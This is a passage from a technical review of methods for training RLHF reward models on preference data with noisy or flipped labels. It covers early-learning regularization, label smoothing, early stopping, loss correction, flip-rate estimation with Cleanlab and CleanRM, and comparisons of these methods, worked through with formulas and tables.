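where p is the model's current prediction and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average moves. The training loss for the image is

−log(probability of the labelled class) + λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

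The term ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum, over classes, of the predicted probability times the target probability. It is close to 1 when the prediction and target both assign nearly all their probability to the same class. The second logarithm is then strongly negative, which lowers the loss. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A target that formed before the model fitted a wrong label tends to favour the true class. The penalty therefore counteracts the label on a mislabelled image. It reinforces the label on a correctly labelled image, and keeps the update large even after the ordinary loss has almost vanished.

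On the image dataset CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, ELR raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2%. With 40% class-dependent noise, which is closer to the noise in preference pairs, it raised accuracy from 80.1% to 90.1%.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a two-class linear classifier first learns the true pattern and later memorizes the wrong labels. A reward model that trains only a linear output layer on frozen features is such a classifier, because its margin is a linear function of the difference between the two responses' features. But the proof requires nearly as many features as examples. An output layer with 4,096 features and 400,000 training pairs has about one feature per hundred pairs, far too few to memorize random labels. The theorem therefore applies to reward models more by analogy than directly.

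### The penalty for a preference pair

With two responses, one probability describes the whole prediction. Let p = σ(m) be the model's probability for the labelled order, and let t be the running average of that probability. Then

⟨p, t⟩ = pt + (1 − p)(1 − t)

and the loss becomes

−log p + λ log(p + t − 2pt)

Since the derivative of p with respect to m is p(1 − p), the gradient of this loss in the margin is

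−(1 − p) + λ p(1 − p)(1 − 2t) / (p + t − 2pt)

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry gradient. It is always negative, so it raises the margin during training. The second term is positive when t is below one half, so the penalty opposes any label the model has tended to disagree with.

Suppose the label on an obvious pair is flipped, and the model has consistently given the labelled order a probability of 10%, so p = t = 0.1. The label then contributes −0.9 to the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin, and the penalty contributes +0.4λ. At λ = 3, the value Liu and colleagues chose for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the total is +0.3, so training lowers the margin further and moves the model away from the flipped label.

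Whenever the target equals the current prediction, the penalty term simplifies to λ(1 − 2p)/2:

| p = t | Label alone | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −1.30 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.50 | +0.30 |

At λ = 1, the value chosen for class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, every pair has the same influence on the margin. Flipped labels no longer produce larger gradients than correct ones, but they still affect training. At λ = 3, the update reverses when p falls below 0.25, which corresponds to a loss above 1.39, so ELR resembles a filter that gradually flips suspect labels.

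### Surprising pairs and close pairs

The formula contains only p and t, so ELR, like small-loss selection, treats a correct but surprising label as flipped. If a short refusal is correctly labeled as preferred but the model gives it a probability of 10%, the gradient is again +0.3 at λ = 3. Small-loss selection would ignore the pair, but ELR would use it to strengthen the model's mistake. By the earlier calculation for a flip rate of 20%, about 31% of labels with this probability are correct.

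Close pairs cause a different problem. Suppose annotators choose response A over response B in 60% of a large group of similar pairs. Ordinary training settles at a margin of about 0.4, where the model's probability P for A is also 60%. If the targets have caught up with the predictions, the average gradient in the margin of A over B is

P − 0.6 + λ(1 − 2P)/2

At P = 0.6, this equals −0.1λ, so the margin keeps growing. If λ is 1 or more, no larger margin restores the balance, and a slight preference gradually becomes near certainty. Near certainty is harmless for a photograph that clearly shows a cat, but a reward model should give similar scores to two responses of similar quality, because reinforcement learning uses the size of the score difference.

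Liu and colleagues also tested a gentler penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a pair, its gradient is λ(p − t), which is zero when the prediction equals the target, so the penalty would leave the 60% group at the right margin. On CIFAR-10, the penalty only delayed memorization of the wrong labels, because the targets eventually followed the predictions towards them. A delay might be enough for a reward model that trains for two or three epochs, but this needs testing.

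### The conflict with one-epoch training

ELR depends on repeated passes over the data. In a single epoch, the model sees each pair only once, so there are no earlier predictions for that pair to average or preserve.

The published algorithm doesn't switch the penalty off on the first pass, but it makes it very weak. Every target starts at zero, and the algorithm adds the current prediction before computing the loss. With β = 0.7, the target after one pass is only 30% of the current prediction. The table shows how the penalty grows if the model gives the labelled order a probability of 10% on every pass, with λ = 3:

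| Pass | Label | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | +0.09 | −0.81 |
| 2 | −0.90 | +0.19 | −0.71 |
| 3 | −0.90 | +0.31 | −0.59 |
| 5 | −0.90 | +0.57 | −0.33 |
| 10 | −0.90 | +1.03 | +0.13 |

The penalty first outweighs the label in the ninth epoch. In the first epoch, its magnitude is at most about 0.11, whatever the model predicts. Using these settings in a standard one-epoch run would therefore be very close to ordinary training.

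Rescaling the target to full strength from the start would not solve the problem, because on the first pass the target would equal the current prediction and the penalty would reinforce whatever the model happened to predict. When Liu and colleagues tried a target without averaging on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, accuracy fell to 38%, compared with about 86% for the normal version. Their network started from random weights, as does a reward model's output layer, so early predictions are a poor guide in both cases.

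Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained network on Clothing1M, a set of one million shopping photographs with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong. They trained for ten "epochs" of 2,000 batches of 64 images, or about 1.3 draws per image on average. ELR reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for standard training, but the standard result came from another paper, and Liu and colleagues also balanced the classes in their sampling. Since the penalty should have been weak for most images, the gain may have had little to do with preserved predictions.

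### Other sources for the target

Early-learning regularization appears not to have been tested on pairwise reward models in published work. In 2026, Pan and colleagues still described noise-aware reward modelling as underexplored. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses the early-learning effect in preference-based reinforcement learning, but to sort pairs rather than to penalise the model. Its method trains on low-loss labels, treats very high-loss labels as noisy and sends people the pairs that neither the automatic labeller nor the reward model can judge reliably. The following substitutes for a running average are therefore proposals.

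The way to set targets that takes the least compute is to record each pair's first-pass prediction and use it as a fixed target in the second epoch. But the earliest predictions are close to 50%, where the penalty is zero, so pairs seen early in the first pass would have almost no protection.

Within a single epoch, an earlier checkpoint would probably give worse targets than the current model, because neither has trained on the next pair and the checkpoint has learned less. A running average of the model's weights seems more promising, because it pools many training steps and doesn't need repeated views of a pair. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, weight averaging raised accuracy from 72.5% to 76.5%. Taking the targets from a second network, without weight averaging, gave 73.5%. Both versions still trained for many epochs and also averaged the targets.

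A finished second model, trained on the other half of the data, would give better targets from the first step. If such a target stays fixed at t, below one half, and λ is 3, the loss is lowest at

p = t / (2 − 4t)

when this value is below 1. A target of 10% leads to a prediction of about 6%, and a target of one third leads to 50%. The reward model would thus learn to contradict any label to which the second model gives a probability below one third. Unlike ELR's moving target, a fixed one doesn't let the model's confidence in a reversed label grow without limit. But it passes on the second model's mistakes, and training that model adds to the cost.

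### Moving the labels towards the predictions

Of the methods tested directly on reward models, Iterative Data Smoothing (Zhu and colleagues) is the most similar to ELR. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and uses the original labels for the first epoch. After each epoch, it moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction, so the labels become probabilities, or soft labels. In the language-model experiments, each new label was 30% of the old label plus 70% of the prediction.

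If the model gives the recorded order of a flipped pair a probability of 10% after the first epoch, the label falls from 1 to 0.37. In the second epoch, the gradient at that prediction is −0.27 instead of −0.9, and it reaches zero if the prediction rises to 37%. If the prediction stays at 10%, the next label is 0.18. A correct label that the model gives the same low probability changes in the same way.

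A weakness of the algorithm is that it updates labels using predictions from the end of the epoch, after the model has trained on the pair. If the model has memorized a flipped label and gives it a probability of 80%, the label falls only to 0.86. Predictions recorded on the first pass would avoid this, although Zhu and colleagues did not test them.

Zhu and colleagues also motivate the method theoretically by analysing two responses that annotators compare repeatedly. With many comparisons, the model learns the observed win rate before the labels have moved much, but with few, the labels move towards 50% first and the model's prediction stays close to 50%. The slower learning with few comparisons protects the model against the single unlucky comparison in their example with three responses.

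The equations also imply that a model trained for long enough ends up indifferent between any two responses. This conclusion depends on treating the labels for wins and losses as symmetric throughout training, but the algorithm moves each label separately towards the prediction. The average label and the prediction then settle at the same value, somewhere between 50% and the observed win rate. The algorithm still treats frequent and rare comparisons differently.

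In the HH-RLHF experiments described earlier, the standard models soon overfitted, but with Iterative Data Smoothing the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. During reinforcement learning, the true reward kept rising with the smoothed reward model but eventually fell with the standard one.

Part of the stability may come from restoring the checkpoint with the best validation loss at the end of each epoch. Zhu and colleagues found this step helpful, and by itself it prevents much of the deterioration. The labels were sampled from a larger reward model and contradicted that model mostly on close pairs, where soft labels are appropriate anyway. The experiments are good evidence that smoothing makes additional epochs safer, but they did not test smoothing against random flips on obvious pairs.

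### Updating only some of the weights

Xia et al. (2021), in *Robust Early-Learning*, proposed CDR, which limits which of a network's parameters are trained on the labels. They argue that only some parameters matter for fitting clean labels, and that the others tend to fit noisy ones. At each training step, CDR divides the parameters into critical and non-critical groups. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), critical parameters receive normal gradient updates, while non-critical ones receive only weight decay, which shrinks them towards zero.

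*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) compared CDR and ELR under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, standard training reached 81.6% accuracy, CDR 87.7% and ELR 90.5%. All three used the same stopping rule.

CDR doesn't need earlier predictions for an example, so it can in principle work in a single epoch. However, it shrinks non-critical weights towards zero, which makes sense for weights that started at random values. Most of a reward model's weights come from pretraining and may store useful knowledge about language. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the usual form of weight decay shrinks a weight by only about 0.05% over 5,000 steps. CDR would then effectively freeze the non-critical weights, much as LoRA freezes the original ones. Unlike LoRA, CDR uses the training data, including its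 noisy labels, to select which weights to freeze.

### What early stopping can guarantee

Early stopping is the simplest of these methods, and it has some theoretical support. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study DPO and related losses after a limited number of gradient steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. They measure risk as the share of new pairs on which the model fails to give the better response a positive margin.

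In their setting, every response is a single token, and the prompts form two clusters that call for opposite responses. The prompts' internal representations lie on a sphere with d dimensions, and a parameter γ describes how tightly each cluster is concentrated. If the clusters are far enough apart, the result holds with high probability for N training pairs and any flip rate up to

ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

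Within this range, the risk is at most

c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

where c is a constant. The second bound doesn't contain ε. With enough well-separated data, the model can rank nearly all new pairs correctly even when many of the training labels are flipped. To tolerate a flip rate twice as close to 50%, a developer needs roughly four times as many pairs. If the clusters are diffuse, so that γ is small, both bounds get worse. The result fits the experiments described earlier in which accuracy hardly changed until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped.

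The guarantee applies only to the early steps of training, so it doesn't prove that further training causes harm or identify the best moment to stop. The main result also assumes that label flips are independent of the pair, although Im and Li prove a similar result for labels that become less reliable as the true reward gap shrinks.

Their assumptions about the data are plausible for their test, because the representations were tightly clustered when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that do or do not fit a given persona. General preference data contains many kinds of prompts and long responses, so two tight clusters are unlikely to describe it well. However, if the representation is fixed, the DPO margin in this setting is a linear function of the prompt's features, so the mathematics should be similar for a reward model with a linear output layer.

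### Choosing when to stop without clean labels

Yuan and colleagues' method, Label Wave, chooses a stopping point from the training data alone. After each epoch, it counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. It averages this count over the last few epochs and selects the model at the first local minimum of the average, after a set number of further checks to confirm that the count has started to rise.

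The count falls while the network learns patterns that many examples share. It rises again when the network starts to fit many of the wrong labels, which makes its predictions on correctly labelled examples unstable. Yuan and colleagues found that this turning point was usually close to the peak in test accuracy. The selected model was within one percentage point of the best one across image datasets, network designs and types of noise, and on one text dataset. In two settings, it scored higher than the model reported as best, so the smallest differences in these results are not reliable.

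Label Wave also lets a developer train on data that would otherwise go into a validation set. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% when 5% of the data was held out for validation and 77.4% when 30% was. A large preference dataset would benefit less, since holding out 5% of 400,000 pairs provides 20,000 for validation, and training on the rest is nearly as good as training on the full set. The extra training data matters more when the dataset has only a few thousand pairs.

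For a reward model, the natural equivalent is to count the pairs whose margin changes sign. Counting once per epoch can't show that training should stop after one epoch, because comparing two trained models requires a second epoch, and seeing whether the count rises requires a third. By then, a reward model that overfits as quickly as Cohere's would already have collapsed.

The published algorithm can also check for changes after a fixed number of steps, and Yuan and colleagues got good results when they computed the count on subsets of the training data. A developer could therefore score a fixed sample of a thousand pairs every few hundred steps. They would need to test whether close pairs dominate the count without any memorization, since these pairs can change sign after tiny changes in their scores. The learning rate also often falls towards zero during the epoch, which makes predictions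 change less and less. The developer would need to test whether this hides the rise that Label Wave is meant to detect.

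## Estimating flip rates and correcting the loss

Loss correction keeps every pair and label but changes the loss to allow for flips. The formulas are short, but they require the flip rate ε, which is hard to find because a developer sees only the recorded labels and has to infer how many are wrong.

### The transition matrix for a pair

A noise transition matrix has a row for each true label and a column for each recorded label. If annotators see two responses in order and say which is better, the matrix is:

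| | Recorded: first | Recorded: second |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | 1 − ε₁ | ε₁ |
| Second is better | ε₂ | 1 − ε₂ |

Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, so there are two free parameters, the flip rate ε₁ when the better response comes first and the flip rate ε₂ when it comes second.

Preference datasets usually drop the display order and store each pair as a chosen and a rejected response. If the order was random, the better response had an even chance of coming first, so the probability of a flip was

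ε = (ε₁ + ε₂) / 2

and the matrix reduces to a single flip rate.

This average can hide a bias towards the first response. If ε₁ is 5% and ε₂ is 25%, a developer who has only the chosen and rejected responses can't distinguish these rates from a uniform 15%. A developer who also has the display order can see the bias, because annotators choose the first response in 60% of pairs. About 21% of the labels that favor the first response are wrong, compared with 6% of those that favor the second.

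Even with the display order, the recorded choices aren't enough to determine both flip rates. The share of labels naming the first response is (1 − ε₁ + ε₂)/2, so a share of 60% means ε₂ is 20 points higher than ε₁, which is consistent with rates of 5% and 25% or of 15% and 35%.

If the newer model's answer always comes first, a bias towards the first response becomes a bias towards the newer model. The flip rate then depends on which model wrote the better answer.

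### Forward and backward correction

Forward correction treats σ(m) as the probability of the true preference and converts it into a probability for the recorded label:

q = (1 − ε)σ(m) + ε(1 − σ(m))

Training then minimises −log q. Since q never falls below ε, a label that contradicts the model's prediction has limited influence. At ε = 10% and a margin of −3, the gradient's magnitude is 0.26, compared with 0.95 without correction, and at a margin of −5 it is only 0.05. Forward correction therefore resembles a soft version of small-loss selection, and it also down-weights correct labels to which the model assigns low probability. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, described earlier, is forward correction with ε = 5%.

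Backward correction combines the losses for the two possible labels:

L_b(m) = [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues proposed Robust DPO, which applies this corrected loss to DPO margins. Zhang and colleagues used Robust DPO as a baseline.

With the Bradley–Terry loss, L(−m) = L(m) + m, so the formula simplifies to

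L_b(m) = L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

Backward correction thus adds a constant push towards a larger margin on every pair. Label smoothing adds a multiple of the margin m to the loss, which pushes towards a smaller margin. In a large group of similar pairs, correct and flipped labels push in opposite directions, and the average settles at the right margin. If the network can fit a pair individually, no opposing label balances the push, so the loss has no lower limit and the margin keeps growing.

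The correction also becomes unstable as ε approaches one half:

| ε | Factor 1/(1 − 2ε) | Constant push | Pairs needed to average out the noise equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.11 | 0.06 | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 1.25 | 0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.67 | 0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 5 | 2.0 | 25 times |
| 45% | 10 | 4.5 | 100 times |

The last column compares backward correction with the ordinary loss on the same noisy labels.

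With the right ε and unlimited data, the two corrections give the same margins. In the earlier example with a true margin of 4 and 20% flips, ordinary training gives a margin of 1.3, while either correction recovers 4. A uniform flip rate below one half doesn't reverse the ranking, so with enough data the corrections mainly change the size of the margins.

### Anchor points

An anchor point is an example whose true label is certain. *Multi-Class Classification from Noisy-Similarity-Labeled Data* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) uses anchor points to estimate a transition matrix from labels that indicate whether two examples belong to the same class. If an example certainly belongs to class i, the probability that its recorded class is j equals the matrix entry for i and j. One anchor point per class is therefore enough to determine the whole matrix.

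Wu and colleagues assume that the training data contains anchors, which need not be identified in advance. They first train a network without correction. For each class, they then treat the examples with the highest predicted probability as anchors and estimate the matrix from those predictions. They hold the matrix fixed and train the network again with forward correction.

For preference pairs in random order, the estimate of ε is 1 minus the highest probability that the model gives to any recorded label. But Bradley–Terry pairs are never fully certain. If the largest true margin in the data is m_max, the highest observed probability is

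ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m_max)

which is always below 1 − ε. The estimate is therefore too high, even if the model predicts the noisy labels perfectly. With a true flip rate of 10%:

| Largest true margin | Highest observed probability | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.805 | 19.5% |
| 3 | 0.862 | 13.8% |
| 4 | 0.886 | 11.4% |
| 5 | 0.895 | 10.5% |

An error in the estimated flip rate matters most for obvious pairs. If the developer corrects for 13.8% when the true rate is 10%, a true margin of 1 becomes 1.13 and a true margin of 2 becomes 2.45. Pairs with a true margin of 3 have no finite solution, because the assumed flip rate accounts for all the uncertainty in their labels.

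Overconfidence causes the opposite error, because a model that has memorized its training labels gives some of them a probability near 1, which makes ε look close to zero. The highest of many imprecise predictions also tends to be too high. It helps to use held-out predictions and to average over the most confident 1% of pairs instead of using the single highest value. Even then, the estimate reflects only the most obvious pairs, where annotators probably make the fewest mistakes.

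Developers could also create anchors by adding pairs in which one response answers the prompt well and the other answers an unrelated prompt. The share of annotators who choose the irrelevant response would be a direct estimate of the rate of careless errors, though not of errors on harder pairs.

### Agreement among similar pairs

In 2021, Zhaowei Zhu and two co-authors proposed high-order consensus (HOC), which estimates the matrix without anchors. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes HOC's central assumption as clusterability, meaning that similar examples share the same true label. If they do, disagreements between their recorded labels must come from noise.

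With a single flip rate, two independent labels on similar pairs agree when both are correct or both are flipped. The agreement rate a is therefore

a = (1 − ε)² + ε²

and, for flip rates below one half,

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 82% gives a flip rate of 10%, and 68% gives 20%. If position bias creates two flip rates and the share of each true label is also unknown, the method has three unknowns to estimate and has to compare labels in groups of three.

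Similar pairs are harder to find than similar pictures, because the difference between the two responses has to match, including its direction. For example, two prompts about cooking may each come with a short and a long answer, but the short one may be better for only one of them. If 10% of the supposedly similar pairs have opposite true labels, a flip rate of 10% will be estimated as 14%. Pairs from the same ranking make the estimate too low, because their flips tend to occur together and the wrong labels then agree.

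Close comparisons cause a more basic problem. If pairs have a true margin of 1 and annotators make no mistakes beyond the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model, two labels agree about 61% of the time. The formula then gives a flip rate of 27%, which is the share of labels that name the worse response. But σ(m) already accounts for this randomness, so using 27% in either correction counts it twice and drives the learned margin towards infinity. The corrections need the rate of mistakes beyond this randomness, which can be much lower than the total share of flipped labels.

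### Confident learning and the Cleanlab estimates

Confident learning, the method behind the Cleanlab software, compares labels with a model's held-out predictions. For each possible label, it averages the model's probability for that label over the examples that carry it and uses the result as the label's threshold. It counts an example as a probable error if the model's probability for a different label is above that label's threshold. It leaves out examples that reach no threshold and scales up the remaining counts to estimate the overall error rate.

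When the responses in each preference pair are in random order, both labels have the same threshold in confident learning. If the average probability of the recorded label is 70%, confident learning counts a pair as an error when the recorded label gets 30% or less. This corresponds to a loss of at least 1.20, so the method is similar to small-loss selection with a cut-off that depends on the model's average confidence.

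In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan and colleagues applied Cleanlab to five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
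| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues model ratings of single responses, so these percentages are not flip rates for preference pairs. Their HH-RLHF count is exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in that dataset's training set, so they probably labelled every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad. But a chosen response may also be poor, only better than the rejected one.

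This conversion creates apparent errors even if every comparison is correct. If both responses in each pair are drawn at random from the same quality distribution, a quarter of the chosen responses fall below the median for all responses, and a quarter of the rejected ones lie above it. Even with the best possible predictions of the labels from each response's quality, confident learning would estimate that about one in six labels is wrong.

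Close comparisons can raise the estimate further. In a dataset where every pair has a true margin of 0.5, annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model and make no other mistakes choose the worse response about 38% of the time. A model that knows the margins exactly gives the recorded label an average probability of 53%, and confident learning then counts all of those 38% as errors. The resulting estimate is almost the same as the one for HH-RLHF.

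Held-out accuracy limits how high the rate of unpredictable flips can be. If 39% of the HH-RLHF labels were flips that no model could predict, a perfect reward model would agree with only 61% of the held-out labels. The standard reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained reached 68%, and their two-model method reached 72%, so the rate of unpredictable flips in the held-out set should be no more than about 28%, apart from sampling error. The total flip rate could be higher only if many annotators make the same errors and the model learns to predict them.

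The low estimates need caution too. Pan and colleagues turned the detailed ratings in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF into two categories. If an annotator gives a response 3 instead of 4 and both ratings fall into the same category, the error is hidden, even though it could change a comparison between two good responses. Like small-loss selection, Cleanlab misses errors that match a bias its model has learned. The 1.44% estimate for PKU-SafeRLHF means that a classifier can predict the severity labels well, but those labels could still be consistently wrong.

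Pan and colleagues nevertheless use the low estimates to justify treating these three datasets as nearly clean before they add noise. They also use the Cleanlab estimate to set the share of examples their method ignores.

Training histories could help separate mistakes from close comparisons among the flagged pairs. In some of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues called ambiguous, people also have trouble telling the two responses apart. A loss that stays high throughout training is better, though not conclusive, evidence of a mistake.

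### A small relabelled sample

The most direct way to estimate the flip rate is to relabel a random sample, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using 5% of the data. The precision depends on the number of pairs relabelled, not on their share of the dataset. With a flip rate of 20%, relabelling 1,000 pairs gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. In a dataset of 400,000 pairs, 5% would be 20,000, many more than an overall estimate needs. The developer could use some of that effort to collect several judgements per pair, or to estimate flip rates separately for different types of pair.

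Experts and stronger language models also make mistakes. If the new labels have an error rate of η and their errors are independent of the original ones, the two sets of labels disagree with probability

d = ε + η − 2εη

which gives

ε = (d − η) / (1 − 2η)

For example, a disagreement rate of 26% and an error rate of 10% in the new labels imply an original flip rate ε of 20%. If both sets of labels are biased toward longer answers, their errors are not independent and the formula underestimates ε.

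Relabelling should also identify close comparisons. If experts have to choose a winner in every pair, many of their disagreements with the original labels will be cases where either choice was reasonable. The developer could let experts mark such pairs as too close to call, or collect several expert labels for each pair and see how evenly they split. If several experts clearly agree that the original label is wrong, that is much stronger evidence of a mistake than one expert's disagreement.

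### When the flip rate differs between pairs

A relabelled sample can give an accurate average that still produces the wrong correction. Consider a dataset with an overall flip rate of 20%, made up of three types of pair. In 60% of the pairs the better response is obvious and 5% of labels are flipped. Another 30% are harder, with 35% flipped, and in the remaining 10% a shared bias among annotators flips 65%. The table shows the margins that an ideal model would learn from unlimited data, first without correction and then with one that assumes 20% everywhere:

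| Type of pair | True margin | Flip rate | Uncorrected margin | Corrected for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 3.0 | 5% | 2.28 | No finite value |
| Hard | 1.5 | 35% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Affected by bias | 1.5 | 65% | −0.39 | −0.66 |

A loss correction that uses one flip rate for all pairs is too strong for the obvious pairs and too weak for the hard ones. On the pairs affected by bias, it makes the model more confident in the wrong ranking. A separate rate for each type of pair would solve all three problems, but the developer would have to know which pairs belong to each type.

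The *CleanRM* experiments offer some evidence for estimating flip rates separately. When Pan and colleagues replaced their separate estimates with one global rate, the share of rating variation that the reward model explained on HelpSteer fell from 34% to 10%. They had injected noise that varied between responses, so the test favoured separate rates.

### Frequent mistakes or weaker preferences

Recorded labels alone cannot determine a separate flip rate for every pair. If 70% of the labels for a pair favor response A, the share of careful annotators who prefer A could be 70% with no labels flipped, 100% with 30% flipped, or 75% with 10% flipped. More labels would make the 70% estimate more precise, but would not show which explanation is right.

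Wu and colleagues note that an instance-dependent transition matrix cannot be identified from noisy examples without further assumptions, because different matrices can explain the same data. They therefore assume that the noise depends only on the class, which for preference pairs is equivalent to a constant flip rate ε. Under that assumption, ε can be estimated from obvious pairs, because the probability that the recorded label favors the better response levels off at 1 − ε as the margin grows.

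The assumption fails if mistakes become rarer as the gap between the responses widens. The function that turns a margin into a choice probability is called the link function, and in the Bradley–Terry model it is σ. Changing the link can have exactly the same effect as flips that depend on the margin:

| True margin | Flip rate | Probability of recording the better response | Margin that gives this probability without flips |
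|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19.7% | 73.1% | 1 |
| 4 | 10.5% | 88.1% | 2 |
| 6 | 4.5% | 95.3% | 3 |

Annotators with strong preferences who often make mistakes produce the same distribution of labels as annotators with preferences half as strong who make none. The first case has a link of σ(m) and a flip rate that falls as the margin m grows, while the second has a link of σ(m/2) and no additional flips. No training method can distinguish the two from the recorded comparisons.

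The responses rank the same under both explanations. In this example, the difference is also fairly harmless for reinforcement learning, since halving every score has much the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But other patterns of flips can shrink large margins more than small ones. This changes how much one serious failure counts against many small improvements, and no single change to the penalty can undo it.

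Repeated labels from the same person could provide some of the missing information. Under Sun and colleagues' assumptions, the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model comes from annotators' personal biases. Those biases should persist when an annotator labels the same pair again a week later, but a misread answer or a wrong key press usually shouldn't recur. Disagreement between an annotator's two labels would then mostly measure slips. Labels from different people can't separate biases from slips this way, because both make people disagree.

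### How CleanRM uses a few clean labels

CleanRM obtains the missing information from a small set of trusted labels. It estimates flip rates for single responses rather than preference pairs. Pan and colleagues chose this setting because users give feedback such as clicks and likes more readily than they compare responses.

A response x has a true rating of 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The flip rate μ(x) is the probability that x is rated bad if it is good, and the flip rate ν(x) is the probability that x is rated good if it is bad. A small network on top of a language model predicts both rates from the prompt and response. In the experiments, the trusted ratings came from 5% of the training data, and the researchers added noise to the other 95%.

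CleanRM uses the predicted rates to convert each noisy rating r into a recovered rating:

r̂ = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If both flip rates are 20%, the correction changes a rating of 1 to 1.33 and a rating of 0 to −0.33. These values are outside the rating scale, but they average to the true rating. A response whose true rating is 1 gets 1.33 with probability 80% and −0.33 with probability 20%, which averages to 1.

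The next step compares the recovered ratings with the trusted ones through optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost. Matching two responses costs more if their ratings differ or if the language model represents their texts differently. CleanRM adjusts the predicted rates to lower the total cost. The comparison includes the text because otherwise the two sets could have the same share of good ratings even if the matched responses had unrelated texts.

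After estimating the rates, CleanRM trains the reward model with backward correction for two flip rates. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the ordinary losses for ratings of 1 and 0, the corrected losses are

Rating 1: [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

Rating 0: [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

When μ and ν are equal, this is the same correction as in robust DPO. Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average if the estimated rates are exactly right and add up to less than 1.

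A second theorem gives conditions under which the estimated rates approach the true ones. The recovered ratings must converge to the clean ratings for each kind of response, and the transport step must match responses only to very similar ones. Each group of similar responses must also contain both truly good and truly bad ones, which is plausible for ambiguous responses but less so for clear ones. If a group contains only good responses, the data can't be used to estimate ν, although a wrong ν does no harm there if μ is right.

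This theorem also doesn't match the published algorithm, which applies the recovery formula to each rating separately rather than to average ratings. Applied to a single rating, the formula always turns a 1 into 1 or more and a 0 into 0 or less. If the cost is the squared difference between ratings, raising the predicted flip rates can only move a recovered rating further from both possible clean ratings, so rates of zero would give the lowest cost. CleanRM rescales the costs within each batch, which could change this. The gains in the experiments suggest that the estimator learns something useful, but the theorem doesn't explain how.

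CleanRM may need fewer trusted labels than the experiments used. On UltraFeedback, performance levelled off at about 60% of the trusted set, or roughly 3% of the training data. Additional clean labels made hardly any difference at a 5% noise rate but a clear difference at 15%.

Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work. Flip rates for single ratings do not carry over directly to pairs. If both flip rates are 20% and errors are independent, a pair with one good and one bad response is reversed only 4% of the time, but two equally good responses receive different ratings 32% of the time, which creates a false preference.

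A pairwise version would estimate one flip rate from the prompt and both responses, and the estimate should stay the same if the responses trade places. The trusted set would consist of relabelled comparisons. The developer would then have to choose a correction carefully, because with separate rates the two corrections treat unreliable pairs in opposite ways. These are the gradient sizes at a margin of 0:

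| Estimated flip rate of the pair | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 45% | 0.05 | 5.00 |

Backward correction gives the least reliable labels the greatest influence. The corrected loss is still right on average, but a small group of very noisy pairs could dominate a batch, and a small error in their estimated flip rates would have a large effect. Forward correction nearly ignores these pairs. But backward correction outperformed forward correction on all three rating datasets in the CleanRM ablation, so a pairwise version should test both, with an upper limit on the flip rate ε for backward correction.

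## Comparisons of the methods on the same reward data

The experiments described so far used different datasets, models and flip rates, so their results can't show which methods work better. In the paper introducing their method, SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues trained reward models on the same noisy data with 15 existing noisy-label methods. However, the data were ratings of single responses instead of preference pairs.

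### The test and its results

The ratings were HelpSteer's helpfulness scores (0 to 4), UltraFeedback's overall scores (1 to 10) and PKU-SafeRLHF's severity levels (0 to 3). Pan and colleagues converted each rating to 1 or 0, using the median as the threshold according to the appendix but the mean according to the main text. They flipped each label in the training and validation sets with 20% probability, whether it was 1 or 0, and left the test sets unchanged. The paper's argument is about instance-dependent noise, but the appendix does not describe flip rates that vary among examples with the same label.

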